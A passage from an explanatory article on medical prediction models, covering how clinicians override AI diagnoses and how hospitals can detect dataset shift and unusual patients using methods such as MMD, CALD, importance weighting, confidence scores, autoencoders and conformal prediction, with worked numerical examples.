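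Clinicians do not accept all of a model's output, though. In *Enhancing Clinician Trust in AI Diagnostics*, they overrode about a third of nearly 6,800 diagnoses from a language model. The model had graded each diagnosis by how well the patient's record supported it. Clinicians overrode 15% of the diagnoses with the top grade and 49% of those with the middle grade. For the lowest grade, the paper reports a rate of 73.9% but a count of 99 out of 157, which is 63%.

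The researchers conclude that transparency increases trust. An equally good explanation is that the model was wrong more often when the record was sparse or ambiguous, and the clinicians noticed. If so, they were overriding the model in the right cases. But we can't tell whether the overrides helped without the patients' true diagnoses, and by Meehl's argument, an override rate of one in three is a reason to check.

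Experiments that give doctors wrong advice have mostly used familiar illnesses. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* gave intensive care doctors both safe and unsafe recommendations for sepsis cases that were designed to be typical. *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses* used illnesses such as asthma, pneumonia and heart failure, and gave doctors lists that omitted the correct diagnosis for half of the patients. Doctors should find it easiest to catch a model's mistakes in diseases they know well. The 11-point loss in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment, which also used common diseases, may therefore understate the danger when a case is unfamiliar to both the model and the doctor.

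### Clinicians have a training distribution too

A doctor's expectations depend on the mix of patients she has seen. A general practitioner who rarely sees a headache turn out to be a brain tumour will underestimate the risk of one if she moves to a neurosurgical clinic and doesn't allow for the change. This change in how common the outcome is, called label shift, affects models in the same way. She will also be too pessimistic if she hasn't heard of a treatment that halves mortality. She can correct that by reading the trial, but a locked model needs someone to update it.

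Doctors can struggle with atypical patients even when the disease is common. Most people who have a heart attack have chest pain, and doctors are slower to recognise a heart attack in a patient who has none. These patients don't match the pattern the doctor has learned, but they aren't broken-leg cases, because she has no decisive fact that a formula lacks. A model that weighs an abnormal heart tracing and a blood test without requiring chest pain could do better.

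An individual doctor is at a disadvantage with rare diseases. If a disease affects one person in 50,000, a doctor who sees 10,000 different people in her career will probably never see a case. The 405,000 encounters used to develop version 1 of the Epic model would include about eight cases, still too few to estimate a risk. The doctor's advantage is that she can use a textbook's description of the disease and an understanding of how it works. Language models now have access to the same descriptions, so this advantage over software is not as clear as it was.

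Early in the pandemic, nurses in Michigan noticed that something was wrong with the sepsis alerts. But recognising that a model has stopped working is a different skill from predicting which patients will die, and in March 2020 COVID-19 was as new to clinicians as it was to the models. To show that doctors would have predicted better than the Epic Deterioration Index, someone would have had to record the doctors' predictions for the same patients at the time.

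Experience doesn't correct these errors by itself, because doctors often don't learn what happened to the patients they sent home. Feedback may not be enough either. Goldberg gave his judges immediate feedback on thousands of practice cases, and none became as accurate as his simple rule.

A doctor with an unusual patient can ask another question, order a test, call a colleague or watch the patient for six hours before deciding. Most of these comparisons don't allow this. Experiments with written cases give doctors a fixed set of facts, so they probably understate what clinicians can do for such patients. But a doctor will look further only if she realises that the patient is unusual, and nearly half of the doctors in Singapore needed a prompt before they saw why the tourist with a fever might not fit the system's data.

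## Can a model detect patients it was not trained to judge?

A doctor investigates further when she realises that a patient is unusual, so it would help if software could point such patients out. Software can detect a difference between this month's patients and last year's more easily than it can detect one patient who doesn't fit, because several hundred records provide far more evidence than one. A hospital may have to recalibrate or replace the model if its patients as a whole have changed, whereas a warning about one patient gives her doctor a reason to be more cautious about that prediction.

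### Has the group changed?

Subasri and colleagues monitored the Toronto hospitals by combining black-box shift estimation, which uses only a model's predictions and not the records behind them, with a statistical test called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Run the model on earlier patients and on recent ones, and keep only the predicted risks.
2. Give every pair of predictions a and b a similarity, such as exp(−(a − b)² / (2σ²)). This is 1 for equal predictions and close to 0 for very different ones, and σ sets how quickly it falls.
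3. Calculate MMD² = average similarity among earlier patients + average similarity among recent patients − 2 × average similarity between the two groups.
4. Shuffle the patients between the groups many times and recalculate. Raise an alarm if fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a value as large as the real one.

If every earlier patient has a predicted risk of 10%, every recent patient has a predicted risk of 30%, and σ is 10 percentage points, the similarity between the groups is 0.135 and MMD² is 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.135 = 1.73. If the two groups have the same predictions, MMD² is about 0.

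Subasri and colleagues chose this combination because it detected artificial changes, such as added noise, better than the alternatives they tried. On real patients, it detected no shift between men and women. Among patients under 65, it detected larger shifts for younger patients.

The test uses no outcomes, so it can't measure whether a change has made the predictions worse. If a hospital admits more elderly patients in winter, the predicted risks rise and the test may raise an alarm, even if every prediction is correct.

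The test also becomes more sensitive as the groups grow. Suppose the share of patients over 65 rises from 50% to 52%. With 200 patients in each group, chance could easily explain the difference. With 10,000 in each, chance would produce a difference that large only about once in 200 comparisons, so a test would probably raise an alarm over a change that hardly affects the prediction model. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports an extreme case from outside medicine. MMD was used to compare batches of 1,000 unchanged records with data generated by a statistical model of the same table, and it raised an alarm every time because the statistical model was slightly inaccurate.

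### Reversing the predictions on purpose

Nguyen and colleagues designed CALD to detect harmful changes without raising alarms over harmless ones. It works with prior-fitted networks such as TabPFN. Besides the support set, it needs another group of labelled patients, called the anchor set. It tests new patients in batches, as follows:

1. Record the network's prediction for each patient in the batch.
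2. Retrain only the last layers of the network for 50 small steps. The retraining rewards correct predictions for the anchor patients and the opposite of the recorded predictions for the batch.
3. Measure the network's error on the anchor patients, then restore the original parameters.
4. Do all this beforehand with 50 batches of familiar patients, to find out which anchor errors are normal. Raise an alarm if the error for a new batch is lower than about 95% of them.

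A low anchor error triggers the alarm because the network can reverse its predictions for new patients with little effect on the anchor patients if the two groups are very different. Familiar patients resemble the anchor patients, so reversing their predictions also disturbs those for the anchor patients, and the anchor error stays high.

When nothing has changed, the probability of a false alarm is at most α + 1/(K + 1), where α is the chosen false-alarm rate and K is the number of familiar batches. If α is 5% and K is 50, this probability is at most 7.0%, so a hospital that tests one batch a week should expect no more than three or four false alarms a year.

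The bound applies only if the hospital fixes all the settings in advance. For their main results, Nguyen and colleagues chose the size of the retraining steps partly using data they knew had changed, so the bound doesn't cover those results. With a fixed step size, average detection was similar and false alarms stayed close to the bound.

CALD has no similar guarantee of detecting a harmful change. The main theorem shows that the anchor error will be lower on average for changed patients, but only if they are so different that the two goals of the retraining hardly interfere with each other. The researchers checked ten benchmarks, and none met this condition. When they measured the interference directly, it was weaker for the changed patients in nine of the ten, as the theory predicts, but the difference was smallest or absent in an image dataset and in the heart disease data from Cleveland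 and Hungary.

These are the shares of batches that triggered an alarm in the three medical datasets, with every detector set to a false-alarm rate of 5% on unchanged data:

| Detector | Diabetes readmissions (accuracy rose 2.3 points) | Cancer in tissue images (accuracy fell 8.9 points) | Heart disease (accuracy fell 15.6 points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Black-box detection from predicted probabilities | 60% | 94% | 81% |
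| Highest predicted probability | 36% | 97% | 74% |
| CALD with TabPFN | 92% | 19% | 71% |
| CALD with TabICL, a similar network | 100% | 100% | 71% |

A good detector would have a low figure in the first column and high figures in the other two. MMD raised an alarm every time, including for the diabetes patients, for whom the predictions had become more accurate. On these datasets, CALD did no better than a simple check of the highest predicted probability.

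The full comparison covers 14 datasets, seven with harmful changes and seven with harmless ones. On average, the simple check raised an alarm for 95% of the harmful batches and 55% of the harmless ones. CALD raised an alarm for 95% and 43% with TabICL, and for 77% and 53% with TabPFN. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that CALD offers the best trade-off of the methods they compared, but these averages support that only when CALD uses TabICL.

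They also prove that a detector of this kind can't match its alarms exactly to drops in accuracy. Accuracy falls only if more patients are of the kinds the model gets wrong, but CALD also reacts when the mix changes among patients the model gets right.

### Estimating the error before outcomes arrive

A hospital can also try to estimate how accurate the model will be for its new patients. Importance weighting does this when only the mix of patients has changed and all the outcomes in the original data are known. *Beyond the Training Distribution* extends it to data in which some outcomes are missing because doctors didn't order the test that would reveal them. Each patient with a known outcome receives the weight

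(P_new(x) / P_old(x)) × (1 / probability of being tested, given x)

Suppose again that a model misclassifies 5% of patients under 65 and 15% of older ones, and that older patients make up 20% of patients at the old hospital and 60% at the new one. Doctors at the old hospital tested 25% of the younger patients and 80% of the older ones.

| Patients at the old hospital | Number | Tested | Errors among those tested | Weight |
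|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 65 | 800 | 200 | 10 | 0.5 / 0.25 = 2 |
| 65 and over | 200 | 160 | 24 | 3 / 0.8 = 3.75 |

The weighted errors add up to 110 and the weighted patients to 1,000, so the estimated error rate at the new hospital is 11%, which is correct. Without weights, the estimate would be 9.4%. Correcting only for the missing tests would give 7%, and correcting only for age would give 13.3%.

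The paper's method also predicts the model's error for each kind of patient and combines the two estimates. In experiments with the eICU intensive care records, its combined estimate was closer to the true error than those of methods that correct for only one of the problems.

The estimate depends on two assumptions that the data can't confirm. Doctors' decisions to test must depend only on recorded characteristics and chance, and patients with the same characteristics must have the same risk at both hospitals.

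### Why confidence doesn't prove familiarity

For a single patient, the simplest check is the model's confidence, meaning the probability it gives to the most likely outcome. But confidence is often high for patients unlike those in the training data. The logistic regression described earlier gives a 70-year-old a risk of 10% and adds 0.05 to its sum for each year of age. If someone types 700 instead of 70, the sum rises by 31.5 and the predicted risk, and therefore the model's confidence, becomes practically 100%, even though no patient can be that old. Gradient boosting would be as confident about this patient as about the oldest ones in its training data.

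Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Ciná (2023), in *Unmasking the Chameleons*, tested this by multiplying one measurement in intensive care records by 10, 100 or 1,000. They then calculated an AUROC, here the chance that an altered record looks more unusual than an unaltered one. These are their results for eICU:

| Score | × 10 | × 100 | × 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low confidence, standard neural network | 0.41 | 0.27 | 0.14 |
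| Low confidence, transformer | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| Reconstruction error of an autoencoder | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.90 |

The standard network became more confident as the error grew. A transformer, the type of network used in language models, did better, and an autoencoder, which doesn't use the prediction, did better still.

Real diseases can also produce false confidence. *Enhancing Clinical Classifier Robustness with Deep Representation Learning Based OOD Detection* (2026) warns that a tumour classifier can occasionally give a high-confidence diagnosis for a type of tumour that wasn't in its training data. In *Uncertainty Identifies Difficult Samples Across Methods* (2026), models were generally less certain about skin lesions that more of them got wrong, but they were confident again about the lesions that nearly all of them got wrong.

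Low confidence doesn't prove that a patient is unlike those in the training data. A patient who closely resembles thousands of them will have a predicted risk near 50% if half of those thousands had the outcome.

### Distance from the training patients

Other methods measure how far a patient's record is from the training records, or how rare such a record would be among them. The Mahalanobis distance, for example, accounts for which measurements usually rise and fall together. Suppose two blood measurements have a correlation of 0.9, and a patient is 1.5 standard deviations above average on both. Her distance from the average patient is 1.5. If she is instead 1.5 above average on one and 1.5 below on the other, her distance is 6.7, because that combination is very rare even though each value is ordinary on its own.

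An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses each record into a few numbers and then reconstructs the record from them. Developers train it on the original patients, and it usually reconstructs unfamiliar records less accurately, so the size of its error can serve as a score for how unfamiliar a record is.

These scores are based on the assumption that a model is poorly equipped to predict outcomes for patients with unusual records. Lu and Ishwaran (2026), in *General OOD detection via model-aware and subspace-aware variable priority*, object that a patient may be unusual only in ways that don't affect the prediction. A rare blood type, for instance, may be irrelevant to the risk of sepsis. Their method uses a random forest to select the variables that matter for the outcome and the training patients most relevant to the new one. It then averages the new patient's distance from those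 patients, using only those variables. The method did especially well when a few important variables had changed slightly, or when the usual relationships between variables had changed.

A familiar condition can also look new when the record comes from an unfamiliar hospital. In *CCD*, Wu, Hao and colleagues (2026) studied this problem with general data tables. In a dataset of gestures, TabPFN's median confidence was 0.98 for familiar gestures from familiar sources, 0.51 for familiar gestures from new sources, and 0.76 for a gesture missing from its support set. A detector based on low confidence would therefore have flagged familiar gestures from new sources more readily than the unknown gesture. Distance scores identified the unknown gesture much better but also tended to flag new sources.

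The study's remedy is to leave out one group of sources at a time and score its records using the rest. This shows how high ordinary records from a new source usually score, so the detector can allow for that. Developers with data from several hospitals could leave out each hospital in turn, although the study didn't test this on patients.

### Disagreement and conformal prediction

An ensemble is a set of models trained for the same task, often from different random starting points. If the models disagree about a patient, that patient may be unlike those in the training data. This assumes that the models agree where training data are plentiful and disagree where data are scarce. The assumption fails if all the models extend the same trend. For example, five versions of the logistic regression would all give the 700-year-old a risk of almost 100%.

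Conformal prediction produces a set of possible outcomes instead of one. Suppose a model gives probabilities for three causes of breathing failure, and a hospital has 99 patients with known diagnoses who were not in the model's training data. For each patient, staff calculate 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the true diagnosis. They sort these scores from lowest to highest and take the 90th, which might be 0.7. For a new patient, they list every diagnosis with a probability of at least 0.3, which is 1 minus 0.7. If the model gives pneumonia 0.45, heart failure 0.35 and chronic lung disease 0.20, the list is pneumonia and heart failure.

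The list will include the true diagnosis at least 90% of the time, however poor the model is, provided the new patient is exchangeable with the 99, as if someone had drawn all 100 from the same population in random order. An unusual patient may not meet this condition. The 90% is also an average, so the lists could be wrong for every patient with a condition that affects 4% of people. The list can never include a disease outside the model's three diagnoses.

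For this reason, *Implementing Trust in Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer Diagnosis* adds a separate check to its conformal predictions from microscope slides. The researchers tested this check on 698 slides of cancers from other organs, for which any diagnosis of lung cancer type would be meaningless.

A conformal calculation can also turn a distance score into a flag with a known false-alarm rate. If only one of 99 familiar patients is farther from the training data than the new patient, another familiar patient would be at least as far away as she is in about 2% of cases. Flagging everyone below 5% limits false alarms to about 5% of familiar patients, but it may not catch any unfamiliar ones.

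### How well have these methods worked on patients?

*Uncertainty-Aware Longitudinal Forecasting of Alzheimer's Disease Progression Using Deep Learning* (2026) tested a model on 300 patients from an outside study. The 30% of records with the highest uncertainty contained about 61% of the errors, so errors were three to four times as common in these records as in the rest. A clinic that reviewed only these records would still miss about 39% of the errors.

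Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking external validation for the target population*, used an autoencoder to group heart patients in a Dutch registry by how closely they resembled the patients a model was trained on. The model predicted death after heart valve replacement through a catheter. In several tests it performed poorly overall, but for some groups it did as well as at the original hospitals. In other tests its overall results were acceptable, but its predictions for particular groups were poor.

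This comparison requires outcomes, but it helps explain why a model fails. If the model does badly only for dissimilar patients, the hospital can restrict its use or collect more data on them. If it also does badly for similar patients, it may have been overfitted, or patients with the same characteristics may have a different risk at the new hospital. The researchers prefer autoencoders to the more common method, a logistic regression trained to tell the two groups apart, because a hospital can share an autoencoder without sharing its patients' data. The regression requires the original records for every new comparison.

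*Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) used disagreement among five models to distinguish newborns from the intensive care patients in the training data, with an AUROC of about 0.75. This is a weak result, because a nurse could tell the two groups apart at a glance and a simple rule based on age would separate them almost perfectly.

The 2023 benchmark by Azizmalayeri and colleagues used two American databases, eICU and MIMIC-IV. The best methods could tell which database a patient came from with AUROCs above 0.99. But when the training data contained only patients over 70 and the methods had to pick out younger ones, the best AUROC was 0.52 in one database and 0.57 in the other. Relying on a network's confidence could again do worse than chance. One network trained on MIMIC-IV was so much more confident about eICU patients than about MIMIC-IV patients that its AUROC was 0.13.

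The near-perfect results may partly reflect differences in how the hospitals recorded data. The failures may be less serious than they look, because many patients aged 65 and 75 are medically alike and a model may predict equally well for both.

An earlier study came closer to the problem of a new disease. In *Trust Issues*, Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà (2020) removed groups such as patients with epilepsy, kidney failure or thyroid disorders from the training data, then tested whether various methods could detect that these patients differed from it. None did so reliably, and the only group they could detect was newborns, whose records differed most from the rest.

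### Most flags are wrong when unusual patients are rare

Even a good detector will produce many false flags. Suppose 1% of a hospital's patients are out of distribution, and a detector flags 80% of them and 5% of everyone else. Among 10,000 patients, the results are:

| | Out of distribution | Others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 495 | 575 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 9,405 | 9,425 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

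About 14% of the flags are right (80 of 575). If a flag only prompts the doctor to look again, rechecking about seven patients to find each unusual one may be acceptable. If the software withholds its prediction for every flagged patient, 495 ordinary patients lose a prediction that may have been useful.

If the scores of both groups follow bell curves with the same spread, the rates in this example correspond to an AUROC of about 0.96, well above the 0.75 found for newborns. At 0.75, a detector that wrongly flagged 5% of ordinary patients would catch only about a quarter of the unusual ones, and about one flag in 20 would be correct.

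Even when individual flags are unreliable, the number of flags can show that the mix of patients has changed. At a hospital with 1,000 patients a week, the detector in the table would flag about 58 of them. If the share of unusual patients rose from 1% to 5%, it would flag about 88, an increase too large for chance to explain easily. Fewer than half of those 88 flags would be right, but staff who counted them would know within a week that something had changed.

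### Changes that leave no trace in the record

Any detector that uses only the record must give two patients with identical records the same score, so it can't flag a patient because of a fact nobody entered, such as the professor's broken leg or a blood thinner missing from the medication list.

Concept shift can also go undetected. Lu and Ishwaran acknowledge that their method, like others that use only patients' characteristics, can't detect a change in risk if those characteristics stay the same. MMD, CALD, autoencoders and ensembles would miss the new treatment that halves mortality, because patients' records at admission look the same as before.

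Hospitals can make some hidden facts detectable by recording them. If the hospital in the Singapore interviews recorded every patient's country of residence, a detector that used this field could flag the tourist as unlike the patients whose data was used to build the antibiotic system. Her doctor would still need a laboratory test, or data on resistance in South India, to choose a better antibiotic.
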